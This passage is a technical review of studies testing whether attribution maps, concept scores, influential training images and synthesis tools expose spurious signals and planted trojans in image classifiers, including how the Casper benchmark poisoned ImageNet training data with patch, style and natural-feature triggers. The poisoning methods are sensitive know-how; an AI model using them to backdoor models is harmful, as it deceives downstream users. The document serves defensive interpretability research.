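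For the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used the knee X-rays from the hospital-tag example, a collection of hand X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds. There were 12,282 hand X-rays for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing. The task was to place each hand in one of five stages of development, from infancy to post-puberty, which radiologists routinely do by examining the bones. The researchers trained two kinds of convolutional network, a small one with six layers and a ResNet-50, and averaged their results over five training runs with different random starting points.

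They planted three signals, one at a time:

- **Tag:** a small label with the letters "MGH", placed on the image.
- **Stripe:** a distinctive pair of vertical stripes.
- **Blur:** a blurred background, with the hand, knee or dog left sharp.

Each signal appeared only with one target class, such as pre-puberty for the hands. The researchers could draw a mask for each signal because it occupies a known part of the image. They describe the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible, since blurring adds nothing distinct that a viewer would notice.

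The researchers checked that each network had learned its flaw by using the spurious score, the share of predictions that switch to the target class when the signal is added to clean images. Suppose a network puts 160 of the 200 hand test images outside the pre-puberty class. The researchers add the tag to all 160, and 144 of the predictions change to pre-puberty. The score is 144/160 = 0.90, which is above the cut-off of 0.85, so they accept the network as flawed. If only 12 predictions changed, the score would be 0.075, below the 0.1 limit for a normal model. A network with 60 changes would score 0.375 and count as neither flawed nor normal.

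Checking a normal network against every class and every signal takes 15 scores for the hand X-rays and 30 for the dogs. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out only the three signals they planted, so a network that passes could still rely on some other spurious signal already in the data.

The cut-offs also limit the study to strong flaws. In every flawed network, the signal could override the rest of the image in more than 85% of cases. A tag that changed the prediction only when the network was otherwise unsure might be harder to find.

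### Four comparisons between maps

An engineer usually has one network and doesn't know whether it is flawed. The experimenters had both flawed and normal networks, and could run each on clean images and on signal images. They combined these into four measures, all scored by SSIM for attribution maps:

| Measure | Map | Compared with | Images used | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
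| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Flawed model's | Mask of the signal | Signal images | The map marks the signal |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Flawed model's | Normal model's map | Clean images | The flawed model's map looks normal |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal model's | Flawed model's map | Signal images | The normal model's map looks like a flawed model's |
| False alarm, ground truth (FAM-GT) | Normal model's | Mask of the signal | Signal images | The map marks a signal that the model does not rely on |

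A good method would have a high K-SSD and low scores on the other three. K-SSD repeats the kind of test used in 2020, where the experimenters know the signal and have images that contain it. CCM is the measure meant to represent an unknown signal, where an engineer has only clean X-rays and would have to notice something odd about their maps.

The false alarm measures matter because a map that highlights the tag is useful evidence only if a normal network's map would not highlight it too. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted on one map needs a second network to check this.

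### Maps of tagged images

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored within 0.10 of the plain gradient on every measure, so the table gives only the gradient and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues did not report FAM-GT for the blur.

| Images and method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Tag: FAM-GT | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: CCM | Blur: FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
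| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The K-SSD scores for the tag agree with the 2020 result. When a flawed network received a tagged image, its attribution maps matched the tag's outline moderately well, and the guided backpropagation maps matched it best. Results for the stripes were similar.

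However, the normal networks' maps marked the tag too. The clearest example is in the row for dogs and the gradient. The gradient map of a tagged dog matched the mask of the tag slightly better for the normal network, which ignored the tag, than for the flawed network, which depended on it. The average scores were 0.76 and 0.71, each with a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

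Suppose the engineer has one of these two dog classifiers, happens to open a tagged photograph, and finds the tag highlighted on the gradient map. She would probably conclude that the network relies on the tag. But she would have seen much the same thing with the other classifier, and the two maps were also moderately similar overall (0.59 in the FAM column). So although the map correctly locates the tag, it does not help her detect the flaw.

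That row is the only one of the twelve combinations of images and method in which the normal network's map matched the tag better. In the other eleven, the flawed network's map matched it better, by 0.01 to 0.21. The gaps were largest on hand X-rays, at 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation. On dogs, no gap exceeded 0.07. So the maps carried some information about which network was flawed, but to use it an engineer would have to know how brightly a normal network's map marks the same tag.

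A network's map can mark something the network does not rely on, because a gradient measures how the score responds to a slight change in brightness. Lettering with sharp edges may affect the score a little without changing the predicted class. Shah and colleagues found in 2021 that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks often fail to indicate the features the networks depend on. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this finding might explain some of their own odder results with known signals. Saturation could also contribute by lowering the gradient at the tag in the flawed network.

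The 2020 study had documented a further problem with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This ruins the classifier, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed visually the same. The method tends to draw whatever is conspicuous in the image, such as a tag on an X-ray, which would explain why it scored high for the tag even when it should have scored low. An investigator who judged methods by K-SSD alone would choose guided backpropagation, although it also gave the most false alarms.

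### Maps of clean images

If no image contains the tag, the engineer can detect the flaw from the network's maps only if they look wrong in some other way. Guided backpropagation was unlikely to help, because its maps of clean images looked much the same whether or not the network was flawed (CCM scores from 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag).

With the other three methods, the CCM scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps from the two networks did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not indicate an unknown signal. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) criticizes these measures and reports that maps often do contain information about the flaw in a form people can't see. A difference between two maps helps only an engineer who has both, and even then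 it does not suggest what the signal is, because nothing in a map of an untagged hand would make the engineer think of a hospital label.

Adebayo and colleagues put more weight on comparing FAM with CCM. FAM was higher in eleven of the twelve tag combinations, so the flawed and normal networks' maps usually looked more alike on tagged images than on clean ones. The researchers take this to mean that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to warning of a flaw when the signal is absent. An investigator would want the maps to differ more on tagged images, where the two networks behave most differently.

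### The blurred background

The methods did much worse on the blur, even with signal images and a known answer. K-SSD ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and collections, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. Guided backpropagation had the best score for tagged hands and the worst for blurred ones. This fits the idea that guided backpropagation draws conspicuous details, which blurring a background removes.

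Even a perfect map of the blur might not help much. It would mark the whole background, and a viewer could conclude that the network relied on the scenery, the color or the film's exposure. To identify the blur, the viewer would have to think of a property that every part of the background shares.

An appendix to the longer version of the paper includes another score, under a different name, that seems to make the same comparison as K-SSD. For hand X-rays with the blur, this score ranges from 0.49 to 0.92, whereas K-SSD ranges from 0.13 to 0.21. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and their discussion follows the lower figures. A 2021 assessment by Zhou and colleagues, which they cite, supports their general finding that attribution methods are ineffective for non-visible signals.

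### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also ran the same comparisons on two kinds of explanation other than attribution maps.

One was TCAV, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced to measure how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes for zebras. The user collects example images of the concept and random images. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network, which gives a direction that represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

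For the hand X-rays, the concepts included the wrist, the two forearm bones and several finger joints, which a radiologist marked on 325 images per concept. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the concepts for each network and tested statistically whether the rankings differed between flawed and normal networks. When the spurious signal was among the concepts, the test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When only the anatomical concepts were included, it found no difference for any of the signals. This does not prove that there was no difference, but an engineer who tested only anatomical concepts would have had no warning from these scores.

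TCAV does seem less likely than the attribution maps to raise a false alarm, because it gave no sign that normal networks relied on the planted signals.

The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their effect on a prediction. The study used the version from Koh and Liang (2017), *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. It estimates how the network's error on one test image would change if a given training image were given more weight in training. Because these estimates can be unreliable for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues applied the method to a simpler model trained to imitate each network.

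When a test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images for the flawed network contained it too. An engineer could look at a tagged film, see that most of its influential training images are also tagged, and become suspicious. But a common score for such rankings was misleading. It counts how many of the top training images share the test image's true class, on the assumption that a sound network draws on images of the same kind. Flawed networks scored higher because images that share a tag also share a class, so anyone relying on the score would have become more confident in the flawed network.

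TCAV requires the user to think of the concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tried to remove this requirement with a method called ACE. It cuts images of one class into segments, groups the segments that the network represents similarly, and gives each group a TCAV score. In a network trained on ImageNet, ACE found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for recognizing "basketball". The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the method had led them to a correlation they had not specified.

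ACE can only find signals that its first step cuts out as separate segments. Adebayo and colleagues ran that step on images containing their planted signals. The segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur, and isolated the tag in only 25% of the images. They took this as a sign that ACE might miss hidden signals.

For the blur, that conclusion seems safe, because a blurred background is not a separate piece of the picture. The tag, however, may still yield enough segments. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 images per class and report that TCAV works well with 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and a quarter of 50 tagged images would supply about 12. The check covered only the segmentation, so it is unknown whether ACE would group those segments together and give them a high score.

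### What people did with the explanations

Similarity scores between pictures do not measure how a person would react to them, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. They had to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some TCAV scores, and some the most influential training images, while a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers also randomly split participants into two groups and told only one group that there might be spurious signals.

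Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the researchers reported a statistically significant difference between that type of explanation and the control.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
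| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If an explanation reveals a flaw, people who see the explanation should reject the flawed classifier. Only participants who had TCAV scores and knew that there might be spurious signals gave it a median rating below the midpoint of the scale. The warning did not help participants who had SmoothGrad maps, whose median rating was 3, the same as that of the unwarned participants. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know about the signal, and that only TCAV was effective for people who did.

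The explanations still had some effect on people who received no warning. They rated the flawed classifier 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three. Influential training images also lowered the normal classifier's rating from 4 to 3, so these images made people more cautious in general. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the normal classifier kept its 4, so these two methods made people somewhat less willing to recommend the flawed classifier specifically, though not to the point of rejecting it.

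The success of TCAV is also modest. Warned participants gave the normal classifier a median rating of 3 and the flawed one 2, while unwarned participants gave them 4 and 3, so the gap was one point in both cases. The warning seems to have lowered participants' opinion of both classifiers, which took the flawed one below the midpoint. A median on a five-point scale is a crude summary, and the full distribution of ratings could show a different pattern. Another reason for caution is that warned participants in the control group rated the flawed classifier higher than the normal one.

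Kim and colleagues had earlier found evidence that people can use TCAV scores more easily than attribution maps. They built networks for which they knew roughly how much each concept mattered. TCAV scores closely tracked each concept's importance, but people could not judge it from attribution maps. Each TCAV score is for a named concept, so the user doesn't have to work out what a bright patch on a map stands for. However, the user has to name the concept first, and an engineer looking for an unknown correlation doesn't know which concept to name.

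### When a map can expose the signal

According to Adebayo and colleagues, an engineer can discover a spurious signal with attribution maps in two ways. She can notice that the signal is the main thing marked in maps of images that contain it, or she can notice that something is wrong in maps of images without it. In either case, the map has to explain the target class. Their results give little reason to rely on images without the signal, so their advice covers only images that contain it.

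A program that explains the predicted class usually meets the requirement about the class by default. The chance of finding a signal image by accident depends on how common such images are. If a fifth of the films are tagged, an engineer who opens 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one tag. Her chance falls to about 4% if only one film in 500 is tagged.

She would then have to recognize the marked tag as a problem, and because of the false alarms, she could not rely on the map alone. But once she has thought of the tag, she can measure the network's spurious score for it. If she makes that check, a false alarm would waste only the effort of making it. Attribution maps are more useful in this role than in the study, where people had to judge a classifier from its explanations. This approach works only for signals that a map can mark, that occur in her images, and that she can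 add or remove.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a red patch in the training images, and then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one misclassified sheep could not show the cause, because the patch was not in the image. A method that traces the error back to the training data identified the most influential training image, a sheep with the patch, and marked the patch on it.

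In that example, the investigators started from a clean image that the network misclassified, so they did not have to choose a test image containing the signal. But they needed the training images, which an engineer with only the finished network may not have.

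## How sound is the negative result about attribution maps?

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) based their conclusion about unknown signals on a measure that compares maps of clean images and on the ratings of 200 people. The measure is weaker evidence than it appears because the study gives no baseline for it. Later experiments also found that maps of clean images can contain a good deal of information about a flaw, though extracting it may require a trained classifier.

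### A comparison without a baseline

CCM measures how similar a flawed network's map of a clean image is to a normal network's map of the same image. Adebayo and colleagues count a high score against the maps, but most of the scores are low. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all 18 scores for the tag and the blur lie between 0.22 and 0.42, roughly the range that the researchers call weak similarity. Only the six scores for guided backpropagation, all above 0.6, clearly fit the conclusion that the maps give no warning.

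It would be just as hasty to conclude that the other three methods do give a warning. Two networks that start from different random parameters end up with different parameters, even if they train on the same data and classify equally well. Their gradient maps will differ too. To interpret CCM, one needs to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ:

baseline = SSIM(map from one normal network, map from another normal network)

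effect of the flaw = baseline − CCM

For gradient maps of hand X-rays, CCM was 0.37 with the tag. If two normal networks also scored about 0.37 when compared with each other, the flaw had no measurable effect on the maps, but if they scored 0.80, it changed the maps drastically. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have calculated this baseline, but they do not report it. Their scale for SSIM can't replace it, because that scale comes from comparing unrelated pictures, while these maps all describe the same image.

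The blur results show that the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In ten of the twelve combinations of images and method, CCM was lower for the blur than for the tag. Taken literally, this means that clean images gave more warning of the blur than of the tag, even though the same methods could hardly locate the blur when it was present. It could also mean that the networks in the blur experiment differed more from one another for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

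The same gap affects the argument that maps are more prone to false alarms than to warnings. That argument relies on the finding that the flawed and normal networks' maps are usually more alike on tagged images than on clean ones. But adding the same sharp-edged label to an image may make any two networks' maps more alike. A baseline for tagged images would show how much of the similarity comes from the label alone.

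### When noise scores as well as a perfect map

Cardozo and colleagues found a further problem by applying the 2022 measures to artificial maps whose quality they knew. The networks classified images as hearts or ovals, with a stripe as the spurious signal. For the flawed network, they drew "ideal" maps that marked the stripe or, on clean images of the target class, the place where it would be. The normal network's ideal maps always marked the shape. They also made maps of pure noise for comparison.

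The ideal maps had a CCM of 0.991 and the noise had 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished them. The noise also scored 0.965 on K-SSD, even though that measure is meant to give high scores to maps that match the signal's outline.

These figures also clash with the 2022 scale, on which two images of random noise score below 0.00023. The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. For each small window, it compares the two images' means (μ), variances (σ²) and covariance (σ₁₂):

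SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Programs usually set them in proportion to L², where L is the expected range of values in an image, with C₂ = (0.03L)². If a map's values vary much less than L, the constants outweigh the other terms and the score approaches 1. Two unrelated noise patterns with equal means score about 0.01 if their standard deviation is 20% of L, but 0.998 if it is 0.1% of L. Cardozo and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it probably explains their high scores. If so, an SSIM of 0.4 has no fixed meaning, and researchers can compare scores only if they scale their maps the same way.

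### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS). They train a second classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed or a normal network. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks that were not used in its training. Random guessing scores 0.5 for every type of explanation, so attribution maps can be compared with other explanations on the same scale.

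The idea comes from information theory. If half the networks are flawed, there is one bit of uncertainty about any given network before anyone looks at its map. The lowest average loss a classifier could reach, measured in bits, is

lowest loss = 1 − D_JS(maps from flawed networks, maps from normal networks)

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if no map could come from both. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate of this quantity, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

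Training many networks also let Cardozo and colleagues account for ordinary variation between networks, which the 2022 comparison did not do. For each signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks from different starting parameters. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 of each to test it. To score well, the classifier had to find differences between the two groups that were consistent enough to stand out from the variation within each group.

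The images came from two artificial datasets, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The networks classified the images by shape. The planted signals were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe nine pixels from the left edge, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the results for integrated gradients.

| Collection and signal | EDS, all images | EDS, clean images of the target class | EDS, clean images of other classes | CCM |
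|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.590 | 0.877 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.828 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.810 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.984 | 0.846 |

With the square on 3dshapes, the classifier identified every flawed network from a single map, even when the image was clean and belonged to an unrelated class. The CCM for the same maps was 0.828, which counts as high similarity on the 2022 scale. Two sets of maps can therefore be very similar by SSIM and still differ in a way that reveals the flaw.

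The other kinds of explanation also did better than guessing. Rankings of influential training images scored from 0.795 to 0.887 on dSprites and from 0.675 to 0.867 on 3dshapes. The weakest method, which extracts concepts from a network's activations, scored from 0.569 to 0.744 and did best on images containing the signal.

### What the classifier knew

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about unknown spurious signals, often in a form that people cannot perceive. But the signal was unknown only in the sense that it could be absent from the image. The classifier had been trained on maps from 70 networks with exactly that flaw and 70 without it, and an engineer who could assemble such a collection would already know which flaw to look for.

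The study also had no human participants. Its claim about perception rests on the researchers' own inspection of maps for clean images of unrelated classes, where they saw no obvious sign of the flaw. The claim is plausible and agrees with the ratings in the 2022 study, but nobody gave people the same labeled examples from 140 networks to learn from.

It is also unclear what the classifier was responding to. For clean images outside the target class, the ideal maps scored 0.492, no better than guessing, because both networks' ideal maps just marked the shape. The real maps scored up to 1.00 on these images, so they must contain some side effect of the flaw that a perfect explanation of the prediction would leave out. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a spurious correlation can change the features a network extracts even for unrelated classes. Such a side effect could help detect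 the flaw, but the engineer could not learn from it that the signal was a square.

Still, the maps contain some information about the flaw, so better ways of reading them might help. Part of the failure may come from asking a person to judge them by eye, one at a time. An engineer could also combine many maps from the same network. If a classifier were right about each map 59% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 maps would be right about 97% of the time. The classifier's errors on maps from one network are probably correlated, so the real gain would be smaller.

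### Other tests with planted signals

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, addressed a different weakness in such experiments. A network trained on tagged dogs can still use the dogs, so a map that marks the dog might be right. They reassigned the labels to weaken their connection with the original images, then inserted a new feature that matched the new labels. If there are two classes and a coin toss decides each new label, no rule that ignores the inserted feature can average better than 50% on new images. A network that scores 95% must therefore be using the feature, and a correct map has to mark it.

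This is a fairer test of whether a map is correct, but the results were still poor. Zhou told MIT News that attribution methods often highlighted something other than the feature the model was using. Even a much better way to read the maps would not fix this problem. However, the network in such an experiment depends on a single feature far more completely than an ordinary classifier would, which should make the feature easier to find.

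Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added three kinds of artificial signal to chest X-rays and tested five explanation methods for trained networks, along with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to explain its own predictions. The best performers were Attri-Net and SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of features. The researchers judged that both could reliably reveal the faulty behavior. The 2022 study tested neither. But Sun and colleagues chose the signals and knew what a correct explanation should mark, so their result mainly supports using the methods to confirm a suspicion.

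*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) takes the search to the training images, where a spurious signal must appear if the network learned it there. This is the method that traced a misclassified sheep to a red patch. It compares the parameter changes that two images would call for:

S = cos(∇_θ L(test image), ∇_θ L(training image))

Here L is the network's error on an image and θ is the network's parameters. A small training step on the training image would reduce the error on the test image if S is positive and increase it if S is negative. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a map of the parts of that image that matter for the test image.

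To check these maps, the researchers kept only the most influential 20% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained the network for one more step. Averaged over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead. The advantage was statistically clear when they kept 10% to 60% of the pixels. This is direct evidence that the marked pixels affect what the network learns, which the 2022 comparisons of pictures cannot provide.

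They also ran a larger patch experiment on dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They put a colored patch in the lower right corner of a share of the dog training images and trained a small network at each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks quickly began to misclassify patched ships but still recognized dogs without patches until nearly all the training dogs had one. More of the strongest pixels in the maps of the most harmful training images also fell inside the patch.

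The experiment is a weaker test of unknown signals than the sheep example, because the researchers investigated each network with images of patched ships, which someone who didn't suspect the patch wouldn't have. Part of the trend may also come from the number of patched dogs available to the method. When 5% of the training dogs have a patch, most of the dog images it could select have no patch to mark, but at 95% nearly all of them have one. The researchers examined only five test images at each percentage, with ten training images for each test image.

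### A marker in the corner

A small experiment in Birchfield (2026), *Introduction to Computer Vision*, comes closest to showing that an ordinary attribution map can expose an absent signal. It uses two networks trained to tell cats from automobiles, with 300 CIFAR-10 images per class. In one network's training set, every automobile had a 5×5-pixel white square in the top left corner. The measure is how often the brightest point of a map falls within that square.

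| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Normal | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Flawed | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Flawed | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

In the last row, the images had no marker, yet Grad-CAM usually peaked where it would have been. An engineer who repeatedly saw maps highlight an empty corner would have good reason to suspect a flaw and would know where to look, but she would still have to work out that the missing object was a white square. Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's advantage over the gradient to averaging gradients across a whole feature map, which smooths out noise in individual pixels.

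Neither method's map of the normal network ever peaked on the white square, even though a white square in a corner is conspicuous. This 0% rate contrasts with the false alarms of 2022, but the two studies measured different things. A map can resemble the outline of a tag overall without having its brightest point on the tag. An engineer who looked only at the peaks might therefore get fewer false alarms.

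The experiment lacks a control that uses the normal network's maps of clean images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square, so a randomly placed peak would land in the marker's position about 2.4% of the time. A normal network's rate is probably far below 92%, but maps can favor corners for reasons unrelated to a flaw, and the control would have measured that rate. The experiment also used only one network of each kind, and it comes from a teaching text that an AI model wrote, according to the preface.

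Several aspects of the experiment made the flaw easy to find. The marker was always in the same place, so the network could learn to check one corner, and a map could mark that corner whether or not it was empty. A map would have no fixed place to mark if a tag moved from film to film. Birchfield suggests that readers try shrinking or dimming the marker but doesn't suggest moving it. An empty corner is also useful evidence when there are only two classes, because it points to a cat, but with a thousand classes it would rule out one class and barely help distinguish the others. The flawed network's accuracy on clean images was also so low that anyone with labeled examples would have noticed a problem without a map.

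Attribution maps can fail even when the marker's position is fixed. The red patch in the sheep experiment was always in the bottom right corner, and Grad-CAM still highlighted mainly the sheep when the patch was missing. But that experiment used a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, so it had other features to draw on, and the researchers show the map for only one misclassified sheep. Nobody has varied the marker's position, the number of classes and the type of network separately to find out which matters.

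### Where the negative result holds

In the 2022 study, people who had not been warned did not reject the flawed classifier, and their ratings do not depend on CCM or SSIM. The negative result is therefore strongest for the situation described in the study's title, where a person inspects a single network's maps by eye, has no flawed or normal networks for comparison, and does not suspect the spurious signal.

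The negative result is also fairly strong when a person has to use a map to find a signal that has no definite location. Blurring was the hardest signal to locate in 2022. In the EDS experiments, noise over the whole image gave the lowest overall score for integrated gradients in both collections, although the score of 0.987 on 3dshapes is still nearly perfect. A classifier can apparently detect a diffuse signal from a map even when a person can't locate the signal on it.

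Attribution maps of clean images can contain signs of a spurious correlation, so the stronger claim that they contain none is not true in general. Cardozo and colleagues found such signs with integrated gradients, one of the four methods in the 2022 study. A practical check for unknown spurious correlations would need a classifier that recognizes ones it was not trained on. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, so it is unknown whether one trained on squares and stripes would detect a hospital tag.

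## Do synthesis tools help people find planted flaws?

Synthesis tools can show people a trigger that none of their images contain, but not reliably. For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a network and asked 1,000 people to recognize the triggers from synthesized pictures. People were right 47% of the time with the best tool's pictures and 49% with pictures from all nine tools together, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. In a 2024 competition, researchers also worked out triggers that the organizers had kept secret, but they had more help than an engineer usually would.

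### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues altered or relabeled a small share of ImageNet's training photographs, then finetuned a ResNet-50 for two passes through the full training set. They picked each target class at random from ImageNet's thousand classes and chose triggers that most people would easily recognize.

There were four trojans of each of three types:

- **Patch:** The researchers pasted a small picture into one photograph in 3,000, at a random location. The patch was 64 pixels square and the photograph 224. They varied the patch's colors, added noise and blurred its edges, so that the network would not simply learn to respond to sharp edges.
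- **Style:** They redrew one photograph in 3,000 in the style of another image, such as a picture of jellybeans.
- **Natural feature:** They changed only labels. A separate network found photographs that already contained an object such as a fork, and the researchers relabeled about one photograph in 1,500.

Eight of the trojans are universal, meaning the trigger works in any image. The other four are class-universal, meaning the trigger works only in images of one source class. The green star, for example, works only in images of wallets. To teach the network to ignore the star elsewhere, the researchers included, for each relabeled wallet, a photograph of something else that had a star but kept its correct label.

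| Trigger | Type | Works in | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
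| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill (a bird) | 42.8% |

The success rate is the share of trigger-containing validation images that the network assigns to the target class. It is much lower for natural features than for patches and styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food classes in much the same way.

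### What the participants saw

The researchers made 100 pictures per trojan with each tool and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's objective. They prepared one survey for each of the nine tools and a tenth that combined the pictures from all nine. Each survey went to 100 people, and nobody could take more than one, so participants couldn't learn a trigger from one tool's pictures and recognize it in another's.

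For each trojan, participants looked at the pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The options were images for patch and style trojans, and words for natural-feature trojans. The researchers chose wrong options that were similar to the trigger in color or meaning. For example, the alternatives to "donut" were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, Danish, pie and croissant. Each survey also included a question with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

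Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share k of participants recognize the trigger and everyone else guesses evenly among the eight options, then

score = k + (1 − k)/8

By this formula, a score of 49% means that about 42% of participants recognized the trigger. The correction is rough, because people who don't recognize anything may still prefer some options to others.

### Which triggers people recognized

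The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each type of trojan, calculated from the scores for individual trojans. Each individual score has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversary | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Finetuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
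| Feature visualization, class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualization, class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The three tools that use an image generator did best overall, mainly because of the natural features. With the robust feature-level adversary's patches, 98% of participants recognized the fork and 99% recognized the sandwich. People did best on the trojans with the lowest success rates, so a trigger can be easy to recognize even if it often fails to change the prediction. The comparison between trojan types is not exact, though, because participants chose among words for the natural features and among images for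 the others.

For patches, the best tool was the CPPN version of feature visualization, applied to the class output. It uses no images, yet 97% of participants recognized the smiley from the pictures it generated. 73% recognized the green star, even though that trigger is supposed to work only on wallets, but just 1% recognized the strawberry.

The Fourier versions scored no better than guessing on average, and TABOR did only slightly better. Casper and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that any of the three tools had worked. TABOR's developers had used it to recover triggers of only a few pixels. Casper and colleagues could reproduce those results, but they had to adjust TABOR's settings for the larger triggers in this benchmark.

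Casper and colleagues also conclude that visualizing inner neurons works less well than visualizing the class output. They suggest that a network usually represents a trigger through the combined activity of several neurons, and that pictures of individual neurons add distracting features. The evidence comes from the CPPN version, which scored 24% with inner neurons and 37% with the class output. The Fourier version scored 12% with both. They also report that the software for visualizing inner neurons sometimes produced plain gray images, which may have lowered the inner-neuron scores.

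No tool was successful with styles. TABOR had the highest average, 27%, but the researchers doubt that its pictures showed the styles at all.

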